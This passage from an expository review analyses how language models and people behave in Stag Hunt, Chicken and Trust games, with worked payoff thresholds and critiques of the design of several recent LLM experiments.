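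A second control removes *strategic uncertainty*, which means not knowing what another player will do, by replacing the partner with a lottery that has the same payoffs and known odds. Suppose the model is told that a computer will pick stag with probability 80%. A model that chooses hare even then is probably averse to risk in general. If it hunts stag with the computer but not with a partner it also considers 80% likely to hunt stag, the difference must come from something else about having a partner. The model may be discounting its own estimate, for example, or avoiding outcomes in which it earns less than the partner.

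Varying the odds also measures risk aversion. In Affonso's game, a player who cares only about the average score switches to stag once the odds pass 67%, and a player with square-root utility switches at 84%. None of the language-model experiments below combines a question about beliefs with a matched lottery, so the models' hare choices are hard to interpret.

### How people play

The 46% cooperation rate in the Barcelona Stag Hunts averages over many different thresholds. Laboratory experiments have looked at the payoffs more closely.

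Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, kept the threshold at 0.8 and varied how much a player lost by choosing the worse action. In all three games, two stag hunters got 45 each and a lone stag hunter got 0. T and P were 35 and 40 in one game, 40 and 20 in another, and 42 and 12 in the third. Each group of eight people played one of these games for 75 rounds, with random pairings.

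If 60% of a group hunts stag, hare is the better choice in all three games. Hare earns 10 points more than stag on average when T and P are 35 and 40, but only 3 points more when they are 42 and 12. Groups were more likely to end up hunting hare when this difference was larger. The threshold alone doesn't determine human behavior, so two experiments with the same threshold could produce different stag rates.

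*The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2021) combined data from eight earlier experiments with a new one that varied the payoffs more systematically. People hunted stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to do so. Stag became more common as the threshold fell, with no sharp change at one half. This held after the researchers controlled for people's attitudes to risk, which suggests that beliefs about the partner explain much of the pattern.

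Comparing how often a language model and people choose stag at a single threshold is therefore a weak test. The model could match the human rate by chance and still fail to respond when the payoffs change.

### Personality prompts in NetworkGames

Qiu's study, first released in November 2025, gave the small open model Llama-3.2-3B one of 16 personalities from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people along four either-or dimensions, such as "Thinking" or "Feeling". Each prompt contained a short description of the agent's own type, the partner's type, the payoffs and the history of play. In the main experiment, on the Prisoner's Dilemma, every type played itself and every other type for 20 rounds. Agents answered "cooperate" or "defect".

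In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 5, 0, 3, 1, the agents cooperated 52.7% of the time and averaged about 50 points over 20 rounds. Two agents who always hunted stag would have got 100 each, and two who always hunted hare would have got 20. Two agents choosing at random would have averaged 45, so the population as a whole did only slightly better than chance.

The 52.7% cooperation rate looks low against a threshold of 1/3. An agent facing a partner drawn from this population would average about 2.6 points a round from stag and 2.1 from hare, so even moderate confidence in the partner favours stag. Feeling types cooperated more than Thinking types and also earned more, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma the Thinking types earned more. The payoffs would produce this pattern if each group behaved the same way in both games, because cooperating is usually the profitable choice in this Stag Hunt and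 never is in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Other results also suggest that the personalities mattered more than the payoffs. The same agents cooperated 49.0% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, less than four points below their Stag Hunt rate. Among people in Barcelona, the gap between the two games was 17 points. When Qiu removed all personality information from the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt, cooperation fell to 7.4%, while removing the history of play left it at about 49%. Qiu didn't report these two tests for the Stag Hunt, so the model's stag rate without assigned personalities is unknown. The published Stag Hunt rate mostly reflects how Llama plays 16 characters whose descriptions include phrases such as "value harmony and cooperation".

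The paper mainly studies networks, where each of 50 agents plays only its neighbours and sees how many of them cooperated in the last round. Both agents hunted stag in 59.3% of encounters on a regular network, where every agent had four neighbours, and in 51.3% on a network with a few highly connected hubs. These are percentages of pairs, so they aren't comparable with the 52.7% above, which is a percentage of individual choices. The reported payoffs imply that agents on the regular network hunted stag about 76% of the time. Information about the neighbours may have made them more confident, but confirming this would require a direct test in the Stag Hunt.

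The difference between the networks is less certain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Qiu repeated the comparison with three random seeds, which changed the network connections and the placement of personalities. The regular network had the most cooperation each time, but its rate varied from 47.8% to 64.6%. The eight-point difference in the Stag Hunt comes from one set of simulations and is only about half the size of that range.

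### Taking risks for someone else

Charness and Jackson (2009), in *The Role of Responsibility in Strategic Risk-Taking*, asked whether people take fewer risks when somebody else shares the consequences. Two stag hunters earned 9 each, a lone stag hunter earned 1, and hare always paid 8, so stag paid more on average only if the partner's probability of hunting stag was above 7/8. In one treatment, 96 people played for themselves. In the other, one member of each pair chose for both, without talking to the teammate. People chose stag about 61% of the time when playing for themselves and about 44% when choosing for a pair.

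In *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*, DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old by then. Two copies played each other for 15 rounds, with teammates who were only described in the prompt. The researchers also changed the option names, gave the model personas and replaced one copy with a program that chose at random.

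| Player or change to the set-up | Stag, playing for itself | Stag, playing for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| People, in Charness and Jackson | about 61% | about 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini, options called Stag and Hare | 61% | 76% |
| Options called A and B | 1% | 3% |
| Persona: man | 79% | 56% |
| Persona: woman | 63% | 18% |
| Persona: 75 years old | 74% | 43% |
| Persona: introvert | 13% | 4% |
| Persona: extrovert | 100% | 88% |
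| Persona: competitive | 18% | 89% |
| Partner picks stag half the time | 36% | 38% |
| Partner picks stag 7/8 of the time | 74% | 88% |

In the main result, GPT-4o-mini behaved like people when playing for itself but took more risk when playing for a pair. The increase from 61% to 76% is unlikely to be chance, because the researchers ran 500 sessions of each treatment. But their statistical tests overstate the certainty, because they treated all 15,000 choices per treatment as independent. Once two copies had settled on the same animal, they stayed with it, so later rounds added little information.

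The match with people disappeared when the options were called A and B. With the same payoffs, the model hunted stag about 1% of the time when choosing for itself. The words "stag" and "hare" may have led it to draw on texts in which hunting stag is the admirable choice. A preference for option B could also have contributed, because the researchers always gave that label to hare. Either way, the 61% is weak evidence of how GPT-4o-mini weighs a 7/8 threshold. Its choices under the neutral labels are closer to the best response to these payoffs for a player who is unsure of the partner.

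The effect of responsibility also varied with the persona in the prompt. With no persona, the model took more risk for a pair. With five of the seven personas tested, it took less. Only the competitive persona produced an increase, and a 25-year-old persona made no clear difference. The results therefore don't show that even this one model generally takes more risk for others.

The change in risk-taking is also hard to interpret. In the pair treatment, the other decision-maker is responsible for a teammate too, so a player might choose hare because they don't want to gamble with their own teammate's money or because they expect the other decision-maker to be careful. Asking players what they expect the other decision-maker to do would help separate these explanations, as would a lottery in which the player chooses for a teammate but no other hunter is involved.

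Playing against the random partners is close to a lottery, except that the model had to infer the odds from earlier rounds. Against a partner who picks stag half the time, stag averages 5 points and hare gives 8. GPT-4o-mini correctly reduced its stag rate but still chose stag in more than a third of rounds. Neither pessimism nor risk aversion would make a player choose stag too often. Slow learning or a persistent bias toward the word "stag" seems a more likely explanation.

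A partner who picks stag 7/8 of the time is exactly at the threshold, where stag and hare both average 8 points and no stag rate is better than any other. The model hunted stag 87.7% of the time against this partner, and DeAngelo and colleagues suggest that it was adapting to the partner's 87.5% rate. But the model hunted stag only 74% of the time against the same partner when playing for itself, so the close match is probably a coincidence.

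These results also show the problem with Affonso's coordination rate, which counts joint hare the same as joint stag. When GPT-4o-mini played for itself with the original option names, both copies hunted stag in 59% of rounds and both hunted hare in 37%, so they matched in almost 96%. With the neutral names, both hunted hare in at least 97.9% of rounds. The neutral version would get the higher coordination rate even though its players almost never both hunted stag, which is the better equilibrium.

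### Telling a model to be cautious

In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (October 2025), Justus and Baber tested whether a one-line instruction could produce different attitudes to risk. They used a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid with two hunters, one stag and two hares. The prompt offered 5 points for catching the stag with the other player and 1 for a hare, and gave the distance from each hunter to the stag and to the nearest hare. If a lone stag hunter gets nothing, hunting the stag has the higher expected score when the other player is more than 20% likely to join, ignoring the time it takes to reach the animals.

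The distances give the model some evidence about what its partner will do. In one example, the partner is one step from the stag and two from a hare, so it seems likely to go for the stag. The paper's sample answer is "Stag" without a persona and "Hare" when the prompt adds "You are risk averse."

Across 15 grids, the researchers subtracted stag choices from hare choices and divided by 15. They called a score above 0.2 risk-averse and one below −0.2 risk-seeking. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 70B was roughly neutral and Mixtral 8x22B leaned towards hare. Adding a sentence about risk moved both models in the expected direction.

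This shows that the instruction works, but it doesn't reveal the models' own attitude to risk. The score also counts every choice of hare as cautious, even when the partner is standing next to a hare and obviously about to take it. A player with no aversion to risk would choose hare there too. The study would be more informative if it compared the persona's effect on grids where the partner's target is obvious and grids where it isn't, because real risk aversion should matter mainly when the target is in doubt.

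The comparison with people has a similar weakness. Two game theory experts judged the best target on each grid. Agreement with them, corrected for chance, was 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.58 for Mixtral, but only 0.07 for 30 human participants with little knowledge of game theory. By this measure, both models played better than the participants and so were poor imitations of them. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, mostly answered "Stag" regardless of the distances.

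### Hunting in groups

The threshold can rise steeply when a hunt needs more people. Suppose the hunt succeeds only if everyone joins, and each of the other N − 1 players independently hunts stag with probability q. They all join with probability q^(N − 1). With four players and payoffs of 10 for a successful hunt, 3 for hare and 0 for a failed hunt, stag is worthwhile if 10q³ > 3, so q has to be more than about 67%, compared with 30% in a two-player game. With ten players and payoffs of 20, 12 and 0, the condition is 20q⁹ > 12, so q has to be more than about 94%, compared with 60% for two players.

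These calculations assume that partners choose independently, but copies of the same model with nearly identical prompts probably don't. If ten copies always made the same choice, the chance that all of them hunted stag would equal the chance that any one did, so a 60% chance would be enough to justify hunting stag in the ten-player game. Cooperation among copies therefore doesn't imply as much confidence as the threshold for independent partners suggests.

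**Messages** sent before anyone moves can raise confidence. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used the four-player game above, but each player broadcast one non-binding word before choosing. It built on an earlier experiment in which such messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In the main group, Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 played 20 trials of five rounds. With no scripted player, all four hunted stag in 77% of rounds.

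The researchers then replaced one player with a script that always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare, so the hunt could no longer succeed. The remaining models hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second, after the first betrayal, and 38% in the fifth. Much of the early trust was therefore a response to the messages.

It is hard to explain with a reasonable belief why a model would keep hunting stag after several such rounds, because the script never changed and each attempt gave up 3 points. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good, while Qwen and Llama usually went back to stag at least once. The models that switched averaged 2.42 points a round, and those that persisted averaged 0.45. In one published explanation from the fifth round, Qwen acknowledged the earlier failures but interpreted the repeated cooperative words as a possible sign of growing trust.

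Continuing to hunt stag makes more sense if the unreliable player does so half the time. If the other two players are certain to join, the hunt has a 50% chance of success, well above the 30% needed to make it worthwhile. It is still worthwhile as long as each of them is at least 77% likely to join. In this version, the models hunted stag 61% of the time, but all four players did so in only 12% of rounds.

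El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each of the four players could see. In one setup, each player saw two neighbours' messages. In the other, all but one player saw only a central player's message. When the researchers told the players about the limits, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds in the first setup and in none in the second. When they hid messages without telling the players, the rates were 100% and 80%. They conclude that cooperation collapsed because the players were thinking about hidden information, rather than because they lacked the messages.

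That conclusion is plausible, but the prompts differed in other ways. The prompt that disclosed the limits also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", which is a strong hint to choose hare. The prompt that didn't disclose the limits also left out the number of players, so a model that saw two neighbours may have treated the group as having three players, where the threshold is 55% instead of 67%. A fair test would disclose the limits without the warning and state the same number of players in both prompts.

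Unreliable reports affect choices less than the failed hunts suggest. Liu and colleagues tested groups of two, three or five copies of the same model, using seven models, including GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. The players moved in turn and saw earlier players' reported moves. Each stag hunter received 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while a player who chose hare always received 2. For some players, the software reversed the chosen move, and later players saw only the reversed move, which was also the one that counted.

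When the hunt needed three of the five players to choose stag, it succeeded in 97% of rounds if the software reversed one player's choice and in 12% if it reversed four. Most of that drop came directly from the reversals, since reversing four players when all five choose stag leaves only one stag hunter. Based on the players' original choices, the hunt would have succeeded in 78% of rounds with four reversals. Players did originally choose stag less often as more reports were false, so the reports had some effect on the models' choices.

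To predict the models' choices, Liu and colleagues estimated from the visible reports how likely another player was to choose stag, then compared that estimate with the payoff threshold. The threshold in this five-player game is about 39%, because only two of the other four players have to join. The simplest version of the rule, which uses the share of stag reports so far in the round, predicted 83% of choices across the experiment. More elaborate versions reached 85%, but every version predicted about 62% of Llama 3.1 8B's choices.

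If the rule prescribes stag for most reports, a model that always hunts stag will agree with it most of the time, so high agreement doesn't show that a model calculates a threshold. Six of the seven models generally became more likely to hunt stag as the estimate rose past the threshold, which is better evidence. But the prompt included an instruction to "help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium", so the results aren't a clean measure of trust among selfish players.

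**Information about individual players' past moves** made no significant difference in the ten-player game. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran the game for 20 rounds with copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Every player learned whether the last hunt had succeeded and how many players had chosen hare. The researchers varied how many of the others each player could observe individually, from none to all nine.

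The model chose stag almost regardless of this information, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers had required all ten players to join because lower requirements made coordination trivial. The result is striking given the 94% threshold, but it has at least two explanations other than strong confidence in nine strangers. The players were copies of one model, so their choices were likely to agree, and the prompt called the options "stag" and "hare". GPT-4o-mini's rate fell to 1% with neutral names, so the ten-player game also needs to be tested with neutral names before anyone treats its result as evidence of trust.

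## Chicken: yielding, insisting and avoiding the worst outcome

A player who expects the worst of a partner will hunt hare in the Stag Hunt, which counts as defection, but yield in Chicken, which counts as cooperation. Pessimism therefore lowers the cooperation rate in the Stag Hunt and raises it in Chicken, so averaging the two rates would hide its effect.

### Two unequal equilibria and a mixed one

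The payoffs below come from OVGU's *Chicken Game Results*, a page for a German university course in which students programmed players for the game.

| | Partner yields | Partner insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Insist** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the partner insists, yielding loses 1 point and insisting loses 10. If the partner yields, insisting earns 1 point and yielding earns nothing. The game therefore has two pure-strategy equilibria, in each of which one player insists and the other yields. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields, and the payoffs don't show which one to expect. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out the window gets the better outcome, because the other driver's best reply is then to swerve.

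Mutual yielding isn't an equilibrium, although it looks like the cooperative solution, because either player could get 1 instead of 0 by insisting. Confidence that the partner will cooperate is therefore a reason to insist in Chicken, whereas in the Stag Hunt it is a reason to cooperate.

There is also the mixed equilibrium described earlier, in which both players randomise. Its formula is easier to interpret in terms of what a player gains by insisting against a partner who yields (T − R) and loses by insisting against one who also insists (S − P). Each player yields with probability

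p* = (S − P) / ((T − R) + (S − P))

With the payoffs above, T − R is 1 and S − P is 9, so each player yields 90% of the time and insists 10%. Changing the crash payoff from −10 to −100 raises S − P to 99, and each player insists only 1% of the time.

| R, S, T, P | T − R | S − P | Yielding in the mixed equilibrium | Crashes in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, 1, −10 | 1 | 9 | 90% | 1% |
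| 0, −1, 1, −100 | 1 | 99 | 99% | 0.01% |
| 3, 1, 4, 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 3, 1, 5, 0 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 44% |

The players in the first two rows have the same preferences and the same attitude to risk. A model that insists less when the stakes rise may therefore be responding to the payoffs, without any change in either. Both players also do better on average when the crash is worse (−0.01 points each instead of −0.1), because crashes become much rarer.

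### What yielding can mean

With the crash at −10, a player who cares only about its own average score should insist only if the partner is more than 90% likely to yield. If the crash scores −100, that player should yield even when 98% sure that the partner will yield too. The worse the crash, the less we can infer about a player from a yielding move, because even slight doubt about the partner is enough to explain it.

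A risk-averse player might also reasonably yield even when insisting has the higher average payoff. A player who is 95% sure that the partner will yield averages 0.45 points by insisting and −0.05 by yielding, but insisting also brings a 5% chance of losing 10 points.

Concern for the partner is a third possible cause, and the payoffs determine how much of it a player needs in order to yield. Let w be the weight on the partner's payoff, as in the first section. If the partner is certain to yield, yielding is worth R + wR and insisting is worth T + wS, so yielding is at least as good when w is at least (T − R) / (R − S). This threshold is 1 for the payoffs in the OVGU example, so the player would have to value the partner's points as highly as their own. With payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, a weight of one half is enough.

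A scripted partner that yields in every round helps separate these causes. After several rounds, a player has little reason to fear a crash, so continued yielding suggests concern for the partner or a habit of yielding regardless of what the partner does. A script that always insists is much less useful, because selfish and generous players should both yield to it.

The yielding rate in the Barcelona experiment also combines people who yielded for different reasons. The "Pessimists" yielded to protect themselves from the worst outcome, and the "Trustful" yielded because they cooperated almost regardless of the incentives. These two groups and half of the players who seemed to choose at random make up about 44% of all players, close to the observed yielding rate of 40%.

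The 40% average also covers games with very different equilibria. In the Barcelona grid, where R was 10 and P was 5, the equilibrium yielding rate ranges from 17% (at T = 15 and S = 6) to 80% (at T = 11 and S = 9). These were also mild versions of Chicken, because each player earned 5 points even in a crash, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave when a crash would be a disaster.

### Two copies of the same model

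Chicken is awkward for identical agents because in both of its pure-strategy equilibria, one player yields and the other insists. Two copies of a model with the same prompt can't split up this way at temperature 0. Better reasoning doesn't help, since any argument that convinces one copy to insist will also convince the other. To take opposite roles, the copies need some randomness, a signal or a convention.

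Sampling at a higher temperature provides randomness. If each copy yields half the time, they take opposite roles in half of all rounds but crash in a quarter. If each yields 90% of the time, they take opposite roles in only 18% of rounds.

A signal that both copies can see, such as a coin flip, prevents all crashes if they agree on what it means. Experimenters can also supply a signal by accident. If the prompts call the agents "Player 1" and "Player 2", both copies may conclude that Player 1 goes first.

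In repeated play, the copies could take turns. Each round of turn-taking is one of the two unequal equilibria, so neither player can gain in that round by breaking the pattern, even if it is the last. But identical copies have trouble starting, because if both yield in the first round, their histories still mirror each other and the same reasoning leads to the same move in the second. They need one round with different moves, after which they can follow a rule such as "whoever insisted last time yields now". If each copy yields 90% of the time, it takes between five and six rounds on average to get one, more than half of a typical ten-round match.

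A copy might also realise that its partner will probably make the same choice. It is then effectively choosing for both players, and with the OVGU payoffs it should always yield. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in a range of strategic scenarios, and concluded that models which seemed to favour copies of themselves were responding to the expected similarity of their choices. The models cooperated just as much with strangers whose choices were correlated with their own, so copies may yield to each other without being cautious or kind.

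This reasoning doesn't always recommend yielding every time. Take the Barcelona game with T = 15 and S = 9, where two players who take turns earn more than two who always yield. If both copies yield with the same probability p but draw their moves separately, each averages

10p² + 24p(1 − p) + 5(1 − p)²

The expected payoff is highest when each copy yields with probability 7/9, or about 78%. Two selfish players who treat each other as independent would yield only 44% of the time in equilibrium. If a model yields 78% of the time against itself, an experimenter could easily mistake this for generosity when it may be a sensible response to playing against a copy.

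### How often models insist

Most of the 25 models in Affonso's study rarely insisted. Twenty scored below 0.09 on the study's risk-taking index, which is the share of rounds in which a model chose the risky option, averaged over a standard and a high-stakes version of Chicken. Affonso suggests that training makes models avoid extreme outputs, but ordinary equilibrium play could also produce a low index.

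The paper describes both versions only in words, but the equilibrium depends on the payoffs. If R, S and T are 0, −1 and 1, as in the OVGU example, the equilibrium rate of insisting is 1 divided by the size of the crash penalty. Penalties of 10 and 100 for the two versions would give rates of 10% and 1%, which average 5.5%, so an index of 0.055 would match the equilibrium. If the standard version instead used 3, 1 and 4, with 0 for a crash, equilibrium players would insist half the time, and the same models would look extremely cautious. The first step in interpreting this index is therefore to read the payoffs from the released code.

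The index also depends on which scripted opponents it averages over. The best reply to a script that always yields is to insist in every round, so a low index against it would mean that the model passed up easy points. But a low index is good play against a script that always insists. Separate rates for each script would be much more informative.

Affonso's other results count against the explanation that models yield because they are generally cooperative. Eight of the 25 models cooperated less than 30% of the time in his ten cooperation games, which don't include Chicken. Only five models had a risk-taking index of 0.09 or more, so at least three of those eight yielded in over 91% of Chicken rounds. These models probably yielded more to avoid a crash than out of concern for the other player.

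Other models insist far more often. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models play one-round Chicken against each other, 300 times per pairing. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 insisted in 96% of rounds, while the 3- and 30-billion-parameter versions never did, so neither size nor developer predicted the choice in this experiment.

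The share of exactly zero may reflect how the researchers sampled the answers. They used *nucleus sampling* with a cut-off of 0.9, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least 90%. If a model had to answer with a single token and gave yielding a probability of 92%, it would yield every time. A model that randomised close to the 90–10 equilibrium could therefore appear never to insist. The effect is harder to predict if a model writes some text first. The 8B version may have done so, because with one fixed prompt and a one-token answer, the cut-off would have turned its 96% into 100%.

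The models that never dared also scored highest. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible payoff and 100 the best, the 3B version of Granite got 87.5 and the 30B version 87.3, while the 8B version got 69.6. Mammadli and colleagues describe the game in words, but these scores limit what the payoffs could have been. A player who always yields can't score more than R, so R must be close to the top of the scale and a crash must be far worse than anything else. The OVGU payoffs would fit, since yielding then scores 91 against an opponent who yields and 82 against one who dares. With those payoffs, a score of 87.5 would imply that the opponents dared about 37% of the time.

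If that is right, always daring against those opponents would have scored only about 63. The never-daring models did well because the others dared much more often than the equilibrium rate of 10%. If all the others yielded, a model that always dared would score 100, and the others would get at most 91. The ranking therefore depends as much on the opponents as on each model's skill.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 69.9, about the same as the daring Granite model, which suggests that it also dared most of the time. Affonso tested Llama 3.3 70B too, so his public data could show whether it dared as often over ten rounds. If it dared much less often there, the payoffs, the wording or the repetition would probably explain the difference.

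Such comparisons need a lot of data. In Mammadli and colleagues' Chicken games, a typical model's score varied from run to run by about 36% of its average, while the largest gap between any two models' averages was only 22% of the overall average. The share of model pairs the researchers could reliably tell apart stopped growing at around 150 runs. In Affonso's study, each frontier model played each scripted partner only once in each version of Chicken, so any one model's index is a rough estimate at best.

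### Matching the partner when the best reply is to differ

Qiu also tested Chicken, under the name Snowdrift, with the same 16 personality prompts he used in the Stag Hunt. The payoffs were R = 3, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 0. The agents, all based on Llama-3.2-3B, yielded 52.8% of the time, compared with 33% in the one-round mixed equilibrium.

Each pair played 20 rounds, so the players could take turns yielding. Each would then yield half the time and average 3 points a round, as much as if both always yielded. A yielding rate of 52.8% could come from nearly perfect coordination, so the gap doesn't show that the players were unusually accommodating.

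The agents' scores rule out consistent turn-taking, which would never produce a crash. The agents averaged 43.4 points over 20 rounds, or 2.17 a round. If both players yield, each gets 3 points. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5, so the average is still 3. Both get nothing in a crash. An average of 2.17 therefore means that about 28% of rounds ended in a crash.

If each agent had independently yielded at random 52.8% of the time, only about 22% of rounds would have been crashes. The two agents in a pair made the same move more often than chance would predict, which helps in the Stag Hunt but makes crashes more likely in Chicken. One possible cause is the information about the partner's personality in the prompt. In Qiu's Prisoner's Dilemma, agents without a personality of their own tended to cooperate with Feeling types and defect against Thinking types. Agents may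 also have copied their partner's previous moves.

Matching would also explain why Qiu found no significant difference in payoffs between Thinking and Feeling types, even though Thinking types insisted more. Against a partner who yields 52.8% of the time, insisting earns 2.64 points a round and yielding earns 2.06, so Thinking types should have earned more, as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If partners responded to insistence by insisting more themselves, that advantage would disappear. Qiu attributes the result to the structure of the game, which he thinks cancels the advantage of exploiting others. That can't be the whole explanation, because insisting earns more in this game unless the partner responds to it.

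The agents also yielded almost exactly as often as they chose stag in the Stag Hunt. The two rates were again similar when 50 agents played their neighbours on a regular network. Both players yielded in 56.8% of Snowdrift encounters, and the reported payoffs imply that agents yielded about 75% of the time overall. They chose stag 76% of the time. A player who expects a partner to cooperate three-quarters of the time should choose stag in the Stag Hunt but insist in Snowdrift, so these agents seem to have had a general tendency to cooperate that depended little on the payoffs.

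Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B in single rounds of Chicken, without personalities, and found that it cooperated little after a prompt guided it through the outcomes. The contrast is a reason not to describe the Llama family as inclined to yield or to insist.

### From a single move to a crisis

A language model's rate of insisting in Chicken is not a reliable forecast of how it would behave in a nuclear crisis, even though the game has long been associated with such crises. A crisis unfolds over time, as in the model of the Cuban missile crisis by Dixit and colleagues, so each side can escalate a little, see what happens and still back down later. This changes the decision even if the payoffs for the final outcomes stay the same.

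Take the OVGU payoffs again, and suppose that one more step of escalation carries a 2% risk of disaster. If the other side still hasn't given way after that step, the player will back down. Backing down now gives −1. If q is the chance that the extra step makes the other side yield, taking the step gives an average of

0.02 × (−10) + 0.98 × (q − (1 − q))

This is better than −1 when q is above about 9%. In the one-round game, the same player needed to be more than 90% sure that the other would yield. A model that never insists in one-round Chicken could therefore escalate repeatedly in a simulated crisis with the same goals and attitude to risk.

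If a simulated crisis gives the model a story about rival states instead of a payoff table, the model has to rank the outcomes itself. The crisis is Chicken only if the model ranks backing down alone (S) above war (P). If it ranks war higher, and still ranks winning above a compromise, it faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which escalating is the dominant action. A prompt that describes surrender as the end of the nation could produce that ranking.

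Experimenters can check this by asking the model to rank victory, compromise, surrender and war in separate runs before play begins. They should also ask how likely the other side is to back down. Without those answers, they can't distinguish a model that escalates because it expects to win from one that ranks war above surrender.

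## The Trust game: sending, returning and what each can show

In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, both players have to guess what their partner will do. In the Trust game, only the trustor has to guess. The trustee already knows what the trustor did, so a mistaken belief about the partner can't explain how much the trustee returns. Because the amounts sent and returned measure different things, a single "trust score" that combines them is hard to interpret.

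### The selfish prediction and the break-even return

The trustor starts with an endowment E and sends an amount s. The experimenter triples it, so the trustee receives 3s. The trustee then returns an amount r, which leaves the trustor with E − s + r and the trustee with 3s − r.

In a single anonymous game, a selfish trustee returns nothing. A trustor who sends s is then left with E − s, so a selfish trustor sends nothing. The trustor finishes with E and the trustee with nothing, although sending the whole endowment would have given them 3E to share.

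Now suppose the trustor expects the trustee to return a share q of whatever arrives. Since r is then 3qs, the trustor's payoff is

E + s(3q − 1)

The trustor breaks even when q is one third. Each dollar sent earns a profit if q is higher and loses money if q is lower, so a trustor who cares only about their own average payoff should send everything or nothing.

Affonso takes his human baseline from Johnson and Mislin's *Trust Games: A Meta-Analysis* (2011), in which trustors sent about half of their endowment and trustees returned about 37% of the tripled amount. At these averages, a trustor with an endowment of 10 sends 5, and the trustee receives 15, returns 5.55 and keeps 9.45. The trustor finishes with 10.55, a gain of only 0.55 from sending. If the trustee returned 30% instead, the trustor would finish with 9.50.

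In the original experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, the trustee also started with $10. This doesn't change the selfish prediction, but it changes what counts as a fair return. If the trustor sends $5 of $10, the trustor has $5 left and the trustee receives $15. A trustee with no endowment can make the two equal by returning $5, a third of what arrived. A trustee who started with $10 now has $25 and would have to return $10, or two thirds. Equally fair-minded trustees could therefore return very different shares in the two versions.

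### Why sending is not purely trust

A trustor may send money out of generosity, without trusting the trustee to return any of it. Let w again be the weight a player puts on the partner's payoff. Sending a dollar costs the trustor 1 and gives the trustee 3, so it is worthwhile whenever 3w is more than 1. A trustor with w above one third would therefore send the whole endowment even to a trustee who was certain to keep it.

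Attitudes to risk may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) cites research which found that people's trusting behavior is distinct from their risk attitudes. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), Jackson, Manning and colleagues gave a language model traits such as "Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and searched for the levels at which its choices best matched those of people, using 119,147 decisions from ten game roles. Risk aversion played a key role in matching people's choices in the Trust game.

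These findings don't necessarily conflict. A model that sends little because it is playing a cautious character can match people who send little for some other reason. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit doesn't establish people's motives.

Some trustors may also dislike being let down by a person more than losing the same amount by chance. Economists call this *betrayal aversion*. It can make people send less even if they are comfortable with risk and expect most trustees to be honest. The lottery control described for the Stag Hunt, with a random draw in place of the trustee, would help detect it.

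The payoffs also don't fully explain why some people send half. If a trustor expects more than a third back, sending more raises the expected payoff of both players (as long as the trustee keeps something), so neither selfishness nor altruism gives that trustor a reason to stop at half. Possible reasons include caution, betrayal aversion, dislike of ending up behind the trustee, and a habit of picking the middle of the range. That habit deserves particular attention with language models, because many of them send exactly half.

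### Why returning is not purely reciprocity

Returning money is a more expensive way to be generous than sending it. Each dollar returned costs the trustee a dollar and gives the trustor a dollar, so a trustee who simply adds w times the partner's payoff to their own will return money only if w is above 1. A player with w = 0.5 would send everything as a trustor but return nothing as a trustee.

Trustees who return money must therefore care about the partner more than about themselves, or have another motive. One is reciprocity, rewarding the trustor for a kind act. Another is dislike of inequality. A trustee with 15 to the trustor's 5 might want to close the gap even if a computer had chosen the transfer. A trustee may also follow a norm, such as "give back at least what you got", without having either motive.

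### Subtracting generosity

Cox's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (2004) separates these motives by comparing the Trust game with two *Dictator games*. In a Dictator game, one player decides how much to give and the other can't respond.

To isolate trust, Cox kept the trustor's decision the same, including the tripling, but didn't let the recipient return anything. A player who still sends money can't be hoping for a return. Subtracting the average amount sent in this game from the average sent in the Trust game shows how much of the latter depends on the chance of getting something back.

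To isolate reciprocity, Cox gave trustees the same choice without the trustor's kind act. Suppose a trustor with 10 sends 5, which leaves the players with 5 and 15. In the control, the experimenter hands them 5 and 15 from the start, and the richer player decides how much to give. That player may feel generous or dislike the inequality, but has no favour to repay. Subtracting these gifts from the returns in the Trust game leaves the amount given in response to the trustor's act.

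The amounts in this example are invented.

| Decision | Average in the Trust game | Average in the matching Dictator game | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much to send | 6 | 4 | 2, attributed to trust |
| How much to return | 5 | 2 | 3, attributed to reciprocity |

In this example, two thirds of the money was sent for reasons other than trust, but an experimenter who ran only the Trust game would have attributed all of it to trust.

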